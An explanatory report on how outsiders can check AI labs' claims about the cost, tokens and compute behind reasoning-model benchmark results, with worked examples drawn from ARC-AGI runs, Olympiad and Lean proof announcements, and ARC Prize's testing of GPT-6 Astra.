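# Checking AI labs' claims about the cost and compute of reasoning-model benchmark results

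## What a cost or compute claim says, and what an outsider can see

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. It writes this working in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models take in and produce, and every token takes computation. Developers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model can often raise its score by working for longer, so reports of scores on hard benchmarks often include the price per task, the number of tokens used, or the setting for how long the model reasons.

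Several claims of this kind accompanied OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, estimates that Astra costs less per task than earlier models, although each token costs more. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the firm's index of coding tasks at less than half the cost per task. Both figures concern what a customer would pay, so a reader needs assumptions from other sources to estimate how much computation Astra did or what OpenAI spent on running it.

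### Bill, tokens, operations and provider's cost

People use the word "cost" for four different quantities, and only one of them appears on an invoice.

The user's bill is what the provider charges for a request. Most outsiders reach these models through an API, an interface over which they send requests to a model that runs on the provider's machines. The provider charges a list price per million tokens. In its rate card for business customers, OpenAI gives this formula:

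*bill = (input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached-input price) + (output tokens × output price)*

Input tokens are the user's question and any documents sent with it. Cached input is text the provider has kept from an earlier request to reuse, and it costs much less. Output tokens include both the reasoning and the answer. According to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from users but bills them as output and reports their number with each response. A sample record in the guide's June 2026 version has 1,186 output tokens, all of them billed, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning and 162 are visible to the customer.

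The hidden share can be even larger. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models. They also listed Google and Anthropic models whose users paid for reasoning they could not see. Some charges fall outside the formula. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, includes separate rates for storing text in the cache and a fee of $10 per thousand web searches. OpenAI also charges for the retrieved text.

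Token counts are a better guide to computation than the bill is, but only within one model, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) compared nine models from 2025 and earlier. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. This doesn't show that R1 used five times the computation, because Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

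Operations are the additions and multiplications that the model performs while it answers, and their total is the inference compute. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds on a standard approximation:

*operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The approximation leaves out attention, which relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Erdil adds a per-token term for attention that grows with the length of the text: 4 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × tokens of context. This term is negligible for a short question but may be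 significant for a long chain of reasoning.

The provider's cost is what the company itself spends on hardware, power and operation to serve the request:

*provider's cost = accelerator-hours × hourly rate*

An accelerator is a chip for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. Dividing the number of operations by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the fraction of that peak achieved in practice, gives the accelerator-hours. Utilisation is often low when a model generates text, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token and the arithmetic units can sit idle in the meantime. Providers spread the reading over many customers by processing their requests together in a batch. Erdil's equations imply that the cost of a request depends on how many other requests share the machine, so the same question with the same answer can cost the provider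 more at a quiet hour than at a busy one.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 50,000 reasoning tokens and a 1,000-token answer at $10 per million output tokens, OpenAI's standard list price for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The output costs 51,000 × $10 / 1,000,000, or $0.51, of which the visible answer accounts for $0.01. A 1,000-token prompt at $2 per million tokens would add $0.002.

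If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the operations come to 2 × 10¹¹ × 51,000, or about 10¹⁶. The parameter count is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate for any OpenAI model. With 80 layers, a total attention width of 8,192 and an average context of about 25,000 tokens, Erdil's extra term for attention raises the total by a third, which doesn't change the order of magnitude.

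This estimate assumes an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, rented at $2 an hour. Erdil uses both figures. It also assumes 15% utilisation, which appears in one of Erdil's hypothetical cases. The chip then performs 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and needs 68 seconds, which costs just under 4 cents. The bill is therefore more than thirteen times the provider's cost.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. At 5% utilisation, the cost is 11 cents. With a trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion, and everything else as before, it is 38 cents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which alone would raise the cost in the example from 3.2 cents to 4.4. The bill is $0.51 in all these cases, so someone who has only the bill cannot tell them apart.

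The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for both its serving costs and its theoretical revenue at list prices. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reports that the company put the daily cost of serving its V3 and R1 models at $87,072 in early 2025, on an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That implies about 43,500 chip-hours a day. Theoretical revenue for the same day was $562,027, about six and a half times the cost. DeepSeek added that its actual revenue was substantially lower, so it did not earn the full difference between list price and cost.

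List prices also change for reasons that an outsider cannot see. Sun and colleagues recorded a price of $40 per million output tokens for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. OpenAI's *Pricing* page of September 2026 lists it at $8. At list prices, a benchmark run on o3 that uses the same number of tokens therefore costs a fifth as much. OpenAI may have found a more efficient way to serve the model or accepted a smaller margin, and an outsider cannot tell which from the price list.

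Prices also don't track operations within a single request. An input token of GPT-6.2 Sol costs a fifth as much as an output token, but the approximation above assigns both the same number of operations. In the assumed model, reading a 100,000-token document takes twice as many operations as the worked example but costs the user $0.20, less than half the example's price. Two benchmarks that cost the same can therefore differ widely in computation if one consists of long documents and the other of short, hard puzzles.

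### Run conditions

A benchmark result depends on both the model and the rest of the test setup. That setup includes the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. The conditions below can change the cost, the score or both.

| Condition | Effect on cost | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions differ in price and in how many tokens they use | Versions differ in ability, and some model names point to a new version after an update |
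| Reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks) | Higher effort uses more tokens at the same price per token | Often higher on hard tasks |
| Number of samples (complete attempts) and the rule for combining them | Each further sample adds its own tokens | Can rise steeply, depending on the rule |
| Harness | Helper agents, retries and long histories add tokens | Depends on what the model can delegate and what it still has in view |
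| Tools | Fees per call, plus tokens for whatever the tool returns | Higher where looking things up or running code helps |
| Limits on tokens, time or money | A cap on spending per task | Lower if the model runs out before it answers |
| Service tier and caching | The same tokens at a different price | None intended |

The service tier alone can change a reported cost substantially. On OpenAI's September 2026 price list, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $25 with slow batch processing, $50 at the standard rate and $100 in fast mode. If a report gives a total in dollars without the tier, an estimate of the tokens used could be off by a factor of four.

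An effort setting does not fix the number of tokens a model uses, because the model also adapts its thinking to the difficulty of the task. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "max", and different models support different parts of that range. Since GPT-6, developers can also change the setting partway through a conversation. Balachandran and colleagues found that token use varied widely even when the same model answered the same question correctly every time, so a cost per task is at best an average over runs. Developers can't suppress this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, because OpenAI tells them in its guide to remove that setting whenever reasoning is on.

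Careful testers report the conditions along with the score. In the passage that Willison quotes, the top model in the comparison is "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)". The label gives the effort level and suggests that a second model handled some requests, so repeating the score without the words in parentheses changes the claim.

The number of samples deserves the most suspicion, because it can change a score greatly and may not be visible to outsiders. Balachandran and colleagues ran each model five times on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o averaged 48.1%, but scored 74.2% when they counted a question as solved if any of the five attempts was right. Selecting the right attempt requires already knowing the correct answer, and they present the second figure as an upper bound. Other selection rules, such as taking the most common answer, don't require that knowledge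 and are fair to use in a benchmark as long as the report mentions them.

An outsider who sends one request may be getting several samples without knowing how many. The provider's system can run several copies of the model separately on the same question, then select or merge the results into a single reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses parallel computation when answering. OpenAI charged $180 per million output tokens for the Pro version and $30 for the ordinary one. The older o3-pro, which OpenAI's *o3-pro* page calls a version of o3 with more compute, cost ten times as much per token as o3 on the September 2026 list. These sixfold and tenfold price differences don't reveal how many samples the Pro versions use, because prices are commercial decisions.

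OpenAI changed its accounting with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which have a "pro" mode that counts the tokens from all the work behind the final answer and bills them at the ordinary rate. If the model in the worked example ran eight samples this way, the user would see one answer, about 408,000 output tokens and a bill of $4.08. The formula for operations would still give the right order of magnitude, about 8 × 10¹⁶. If the token price covered the extra work instead, the reported count might include only one of the eight samples, and the formula would then give a result eight times too low. Anyone who estimates compute from token counts therefore needs to know which scheme applies.

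### Four levels of access

How much of this an outsider can check depends on the access they have to the model.

- With an unreleased model, the outsider observes only what the lab, or a tester of its choosing, publishes about the run, as with the preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024.
- With API access, the outsider can put their own questions to the model and observe the answers, the time they take, the token counts that the provider reports and the bill.
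- With open weights, meaning published parameters that anyone with the hardware can run, the outsider observes every token, reasoning included, and can count operations and measure chip time on their own machines.
- With access inside the lab, the outsider can observe the records of the original run, such as the model version, the number of samples, the chip-hours and what the company paid for them.

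Outsiders usually have only API access to the leading commercial models, and it is easy to overestimate what that lets them verify. A customer can check that the bill matches the reported tokens multiplied by the list price, but the provider supplies the token count and earns more when it is higher. Sun and colleagues argue for outside audits of hidden tokens for this reason. With open weights, outsiders can count the tokens in their own runs, but they still can't check the count for the developer's runs. DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, so anyone with enough chips can work out how much compute a given answer takes. But checking DeepSeek's figure of $87,072 a day would require the company's records, because the figure depends on how many chips it had running and how busy they were.

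## Results from models nobody else can run

OpenAI presented a model called o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before it released any model under that name. The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, tested the model and published the scores with token counts, costs and running times. People outside OpenAI can't repeat the test, but they can check whether the published figures are consistent.

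### How ARC Prize tested the o3 preview

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers 400 public tasks and 100 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Total cost | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
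|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 | not given |

The scores are the best-supported part of the table. ARC Prize holds the answers to the semi-private tasks, so it could mark the model's replies itself. It also released the prompt, and attempts and results from the high-compute testing, for others to analyse.

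Much less is known about how the model produced its answers. ARC Prize gives the number of samples but not the rule that turned 1,024 attempts into a submission. Such rules can change a score substantially, as they did for GPT-4o on GPQA. François Chollet, the ARC Prize co-founder who wrote the report, guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, presumably with a second model to evaluate them. ARC Prize also doesn't say whether it counted the tokens itself or took the totals from OpenAI.

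Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's account of how the model was trained. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, which is separate from the 400 public tasks in the table. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

OpenAI released a model named o3 on 16 April 2025, but it was not the preview version that ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the two differ and that the public version doesn't offer the level of compute used for the preview. OpenAI had also tuned the released model for chat and other products, and said it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI.

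ARC Prize ran the new o3 on the same 100 semi-private tasks. The model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 tasks, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize left the high-effort run off its leaderboard because it had too few answers. It also warned that the answered tasks tended to be the easier ones, so the 82% probably overstates the model's ability. If the 63 missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%.

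These results neither confirm nor refute the 75.7% and 87.5% scores from December, since both the model and the available compute had changed. They show that a customer who bought "o3" in April 2025 could not expect the performance OpenAI had presented under that name.

### One token count, several costs

ARC Prize had token counts for the preview but no price, because OpenAI had never sold it. The foundation therefore used another model's price, and changed its choice of model twice over the following year.

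*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reproduces the first version of the table. That version listed a cost of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public tasks and no cost for the 1,024-sample run. Dividing $6,677 by the six-sample run's 111 million tokens gives $60 per million, which was OpenAI's output price for o1, the model before o3. At that price, the six-sample run on the semi-private tasks, which used 33.5 million tokens, would cost $2,010, or about $20 a task.

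In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price of $600 per million tokens, ten times the price it had used before. That raised the estimated cost of the six-sample run to about $200 a task, the figure that Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported. Dataconomy's *OpenAI’s o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported that the estimate for the 1,024-sample run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. The preview had used no more computation than before, although the headline suggests that somebody had discovered a higher cost. In a TechCrunch interview that BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reproduced, Mike Knoop, another co-founder of ARC Prize, said he considered o1-pro a closer match because of how much compute it used when answering, but he called its price "still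 a proxy".

On 10 December 2025, ARC Prize changed the basis for its cost estimates again, to the price of o3-pro, which OpenAI lists at $80 per million output tokens. The estimated cost fell to $27 per task for the six-sample run and $4,560 per task for the 1,024-sample run.

In its March note, ARC Prize had promised an update once OpenAI published an official price for o3. By December OpenAI had published two, $40 per million output tokens at release and $8 after the price cut reported in *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*. ARC Prize gives no reason for using o3-pro's price instead. The table below applies all five prices to the same semi-private token counts.

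| Borrowed price | Per million tokens | Six samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 after the price cut | $8 | $2.68 | $456 |
| o3 at release | $40 | $13.40 | $2,280 |
| o1 | $60 | $20.10 | $3,420 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |

The choice of price also affects ARC Prize's conclusions. ARC Prize ranked the 75.7% score first on its public leaderboard because the run stayed within its $10,000 cost limit. At o1-pro's price, the run would have cost $20,100. ARC Prize also wrote that o3 was not yet economical, since people would solve the puzzles for roughly $5 each. That holds at four of the five prices, but at $8 per million tokens the six-sample run costs about half as much as a person.

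All five prices are for models other than the preview, so none is the right price for it. They also don't show what OpenAI spent.

### Checking the table against itself

Readers can still check the table for consistency. ARC Prize states that the larger run used roughly 172 times the compute of the smaller one. On the semi-private tasks, the larger run used 170 times as many tokens (5.7 billion versus 33.5 million) and 171 times as many samples (1,024 versus 6). Both ratios are close to 172, and rounding could explain the difference.

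The figures for the public tasks do not fit. There, 9.5 billion tokens divided by 111 million is only 86, half the stated ratio. Dividing each token total by the number of tasks and samples locates the difference:

| Run | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | 55,800 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | 55,700 |
| Public, 6 samples | 46,300 |
| Public, 1,024 samples | 23,200 |

The average length of a sample shouldn't depend on the number of samples, and on the semi-private tasks it didn't. But on the public tasks, the samples in the larger run were half as long as in the smaller run. If they had been the same length, the total would have been 18.9 billion tokens instead of 9.5 billion, and the cost at o3-pro's price would have been $1.5 million instead of $760,000. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, and it isn't clear from the table alone which entry, if any, is wrong.

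The first table left out the cost of the larger run, so Willison estimated it for the public tasks by multiplying $6,677 by the stated ratio of 172, which gave $1,148,444. The published token count gives $570,000 at the same price per token.

The current table also contains a pricing error. ARC Prize says it has updated the costs to o3-pro's price, and three of the four rows match that price. The six-sample run on the public tasks is still listed at $66,772, which is 111 million tokens at o1-pro's $600 per million. At o3-pro's $80 it would be about $8,900, or $22 a task instead of $167. The public tasks used 17% fewer tokens each than the semi-private ones with the same number of samples, but by the table's figures each cost more than six times as much.

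The running times are also puzzling. If all of a task's samples ran at the same time, each as a single stream of text, the six-sample run generated each sample more than ten times as fast as the 1,024-sample run. Samples in both runs were about 55,800 tokens long. The six-sample run took 1.3 minutes (78 seconds) per task, which works out to 716 tokens per second for each stream. The larger run took 13.8 minutes per task, which works out to 67 tokens per second.

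If each stream ran at the same speed in both runs, the smaller run would have needed about 64 streams per task, or nearly eleven per sample. Otherwise, each stream must have run much faster in the smaller run. If the samples ran one after another, the speeds would have to be even higher, at 4,300 tokens per second in the smaller run and 69,000 in the larger. ARC Prize does not say how it measured the time per task or how many samples ran at once, so readers can't work out from the running times what hardware OpenAI used.

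### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In the ARC-AGI test, an outside organisation at least published token counts. Seven months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Neither announcement included token counts or comparable figures.

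The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said the company's model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. He said that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language and that three former Olympiad medallists graded them.

Gregor Dolinar, the president of the Olympiad, said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much compute the companies had used and whether people had been involved, and could not say whether the results were reproducible. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes his statement in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The organisers were better able to judge the finished proofs, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* recounts that Dolinar confirmed Google DeepMind's solutions had earned a gold-medal score.

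The time limit does little to show how much compute a model used, because many copies can work at once. At 67 tokens per second, the lower of the two speeds calculated for o3, one copy would write about 1.1 million tokens in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and a thousand copies would write over a billion. Riehl notes that AI models often generate several solutions and pick the strongest, and compares this to a group of students who work separately and submit only their best answer.

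The Sizzle quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, warning against simple comparisons between models because the teams had chosen their own test methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked OpenAI what each problem had cost. The company did not disclose this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and*.

Scientific American reports that in a parallel test by MathArena, a site that runs models on competition problems, five models then available to the public (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1) produced no fully correct solutions. This made the companies' results more impressive, but it also meant that nobody outside the companies had a model that could come close to repeating them.

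### Effort behind the proofs of 2026

The Olympiad entries needed human graders, but a computer can check many of the mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026. Their proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem is supposed to mean, but doesn't need to trust the author or know how the proof was found. A Lean proof also contains no evidence of the effort behind it, because the file would be identical whether the model found the argument in its first hour or after ten thousand failures.

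The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the clearest case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it in November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof within a day or so. It adds that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. Without a compute figure, the title's claim that a $200 plan would not have been enough is a plausible guess.

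OpenAI gave more detail about its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system and links to a Lean version. In a passage quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says its agents, copies of the model that work on a task over many steps, reached the solution about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000.

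Multiplying the two numbers gives at most 880,000 agent-hours, but agent-hours don't measure computation, because an agent may generate text continuously or spend much of its time waiting for other agents and tools. The model's size is also not public. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a newsletter, says that OpenAI put the compute cost in the millions of dollars. It does not specify whether this is what OpenAI spent or what a customer would have paid. The effort also covered all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, so a total for the whole effort would overstate the cost of this one proof.

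A month later, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems and described the compute in a different unit. According to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. ChatGPT Pro is a subscription product, and the announcement does not give the number of tokens or operations in an hour of its thinking.

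Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) attempted the conversion in *On mass-produced math* and arrived at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. Over three hours, 1 million tokens is 93 per second, which one stream could plausibly produce, while 20 million is about 1,850 per second and would require many streams at once. The estimate is rough but can still rule out some possibilities. Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of ordinary Pro use is incompatible with a swarm of 10,000 agents.

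The average also covers only the successes. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the release contains results on 372. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole project used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for every problem with a result. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the number of attempts, which makes this correction possible. But Leech and colleagues found that one of the most important results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. They infer that it used far more than three hours.

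The most usable figure comes from *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). The paper presents faster algorithms for two classic problems: finding three numbers that sum to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many researchers had conjectured that such improvements were impossible. An internal Anthropic model discovered the key algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended. According to the acknowledgements, the model's session used 16 million output tokens without human input.

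A token count is more useful than a number of hours because readers can estimate a cost from it. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, 16 million tokens cost $160. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million, they cost $800. These figures are only a rough guide because Anthropic's internal model has no list price. They also exclude any unsuccessful sessions, and outsiders cannot check the token count.

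A finished proof doesn't show how much compute the model used or how much human help it had. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions*, about an earlier set of research problems in mathematics, that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry and had passed on feedback from experts. For some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called the process less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Only the company could have disclosed this help, because the same proofs could have come from a single unaided attempt.

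A model's result may also depend on material it has already seen. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model behind its proof had been trained on those sessions. By his account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data but did not answer the question about training. The Lean proof is valid either way, but checking whether the model found the argument independently would require OpenAI's records.

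Outsiders can sometimes reproduce a result later with a model they can use. Before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten open mathematics problems. One solution proved the existence of nonsofic groups, infinite algebraic structures that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. The policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk noted, in thezvi's collection of reactions *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that two publicly available models, Sol and Fable, had since proved the same thing in their ordinary chat interfaces. Such a repeat makes the original claim about the model's ability more credible and can show how much it costs to find the proof again. But the later users knew which problem to try and that a model could solve it, so they may have spent far less than the original search cost, which included choosing the problems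 and failing on others.

### The 390-fold claim

In December 2025, OpenAI used the o3 preview as a baseline for GPT-5.2 Pro. It reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that the new model had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark, and had cut the cost of reaching the preview's level roughly 390-fold. ARC Prize, which verified the new score, gave the figures behind that ratio in a post that Willison quotes. The preview cost an estimated $4,500 a task, compared with $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro. ARC Prize described the change as an improvement in efficiency.

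The $11.64 figure is easier to check because OpenAI put GPT-5.2 Pro on sale the same day, which let outsiders run it on the public tasks and see the cost. The $4,500 figure is the preview's token count multiplied by o3-pro's price, a price ARC Prize had adopted the day before. Dividing the exact figure of $4,560 by $11.64 gives 392.

The same division gives very different answers with the other borrowed prices. At o1's price, which ARC Prize used first, the improvement is 294-fold. At o1-pro's price, which the foundation used from March until that week, it is about 2,900-fold. At the released o3's price, it is 196-fold using the launch price and 39-fold using the price after the cut. The highest ratio is 75 times the lowest, although the scores, the tokens and the new model's bill are the same.

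The comparison also depends on which of the preview's runs is used. The preview needed 170 times as many tokens to go from 75.7% to 87.5%, so comparing against its 1,024-sample run means starting where each additional percentage point was extremely expensive. GPT-5.2 Pro cost 2.3 times less per task than the six-sample run, priced at o3-pro's rates, and scored almost 15 points higher. That is still a large improvement, but a single ratio can't express it because the scores differ.

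A newsletter, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, described the comparison as a gain in "computational efficiency", but the prices do not support that reading. OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, so $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 of them, while the preview used 57 million tokens per task. Billed tokens per task therefore fell at least 820-fold, about twice the advertised reduction, because a GPT-5.2 Pro token cost 2.1 times as much as an o3-pro token. Pro models can also do parallel work that the reported token count may leave out. Converting the token ratio into a ratio of operations would require the size of both models and the number of samples behind each GPT-5.2 Pro answer, and OpenAI has published none of these figures.

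## Independent reruns and the conditions of the run

Once a company sells a model through its API, outsiders can run a benchmark on it instead of relying on the company's score. But the run conditions they choose can greatly change the result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score on the foundation's newest benchmark in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

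### How ARC Prize tests a released model

ARC Prize publishes its testing policy. For each new model, its staff write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, then run the benchmark with open-source software. The model gets no tools unless the file lists them. ARC Prize keeps web search off because a search could leak hidden tasks onto the web.

Scores on the verified leaderboard come from the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize has to send these to the provider's machines, so it requires every provider to agree not to retain them. It acknowledges that some may still leak over time, and it monitors the gap between each model's public and semi-private scores for signs of leaks.

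For the public tasks, ARC Prize publishes the model's outputs, running times, costs and individual scores. An outsider can repeat these tasks with the same software and compare the results one by one. Only ARC Prize can repeat the semi-private part. For ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games, it also publishes replays of the model's moves. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the harness saves the model's full responses on the tester's own machine and queries the model again when a structured reply is invalid.

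ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices per million tokens, so its dollar figures show what a customer would pay. It does not try to estimate what the provider spends.

The policy also limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and ARC Prize runs each configuration once instead of averaging several runs. A single run leaves some room for luck. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives results for an open-weight model that scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort and 56.0% at high effort. On at least three public tasks, the model succeeded at high effort and failed at maximum. If success on each task is partly random, the standard error of one run's score is at most:

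*√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120) ≈ 4.5 percentage points*

Here *p* is the average success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For the difference between two runs, the upper limit is about 6.3 points, so chance alone could produce the 5.4-point gap between the two effort levels. Repeating the test would show whether it did, and at $0.04 a task, a run on 120 tasks costs less than $5.

Failed requests cause a different problem. In 2025, o3 and o4-mini at high effort each left most of ARC Prize's semi-private tasks unanswered. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts missing answers as wrong. This prevents a model from benefiting by skipping hard tasks, but it also penalises the model for timeouts that may be unrelated to its ability.

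### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with that baseline, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. To score 100%, a model must complete every level in no more actions than the baseline.

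ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning efforts with each of two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. These are the semi-private results:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
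|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores differ in both harness and effort, because ARC Prize chose the best score for each harness. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third. With the adapter, high effort scored 1.3 points higher than maximum effort, but each was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

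Each of the twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the exception. Together they come to $358,503 at list prices, so few other organisations could afford to repeat them all. ARC Prize accepts API credits from AI labs and says that donors have no influence over its tests, but it doesn't say who paid for these runs.

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting with either harness, which may be because the model made fewer moves. The cost of a game depends on the number of moves as well as the tokens spent on thinking. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. If it needs more moves at lower effort, those moves could cost more than the shorter thinking saves. This explanation is plausible but untested, because ARC Prize doesn't give action counts for the other settings.

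### What the adapter keeps between requests

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness roughly five weeks before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's researchers investigated a 7.8% score for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters.

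The provider adapter avoids both losses:

1. The model receives the state of the game, reasons about it and returns a move.
2. The adapter preserves the reasoning for the next request, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.
3. The model sees the new state of the game together with its earlier reasoning, so it can continue a plan or correct it.
4. When the conversation becomes too long, a feature called compaction condenses it, and the model continues from the shorter version.

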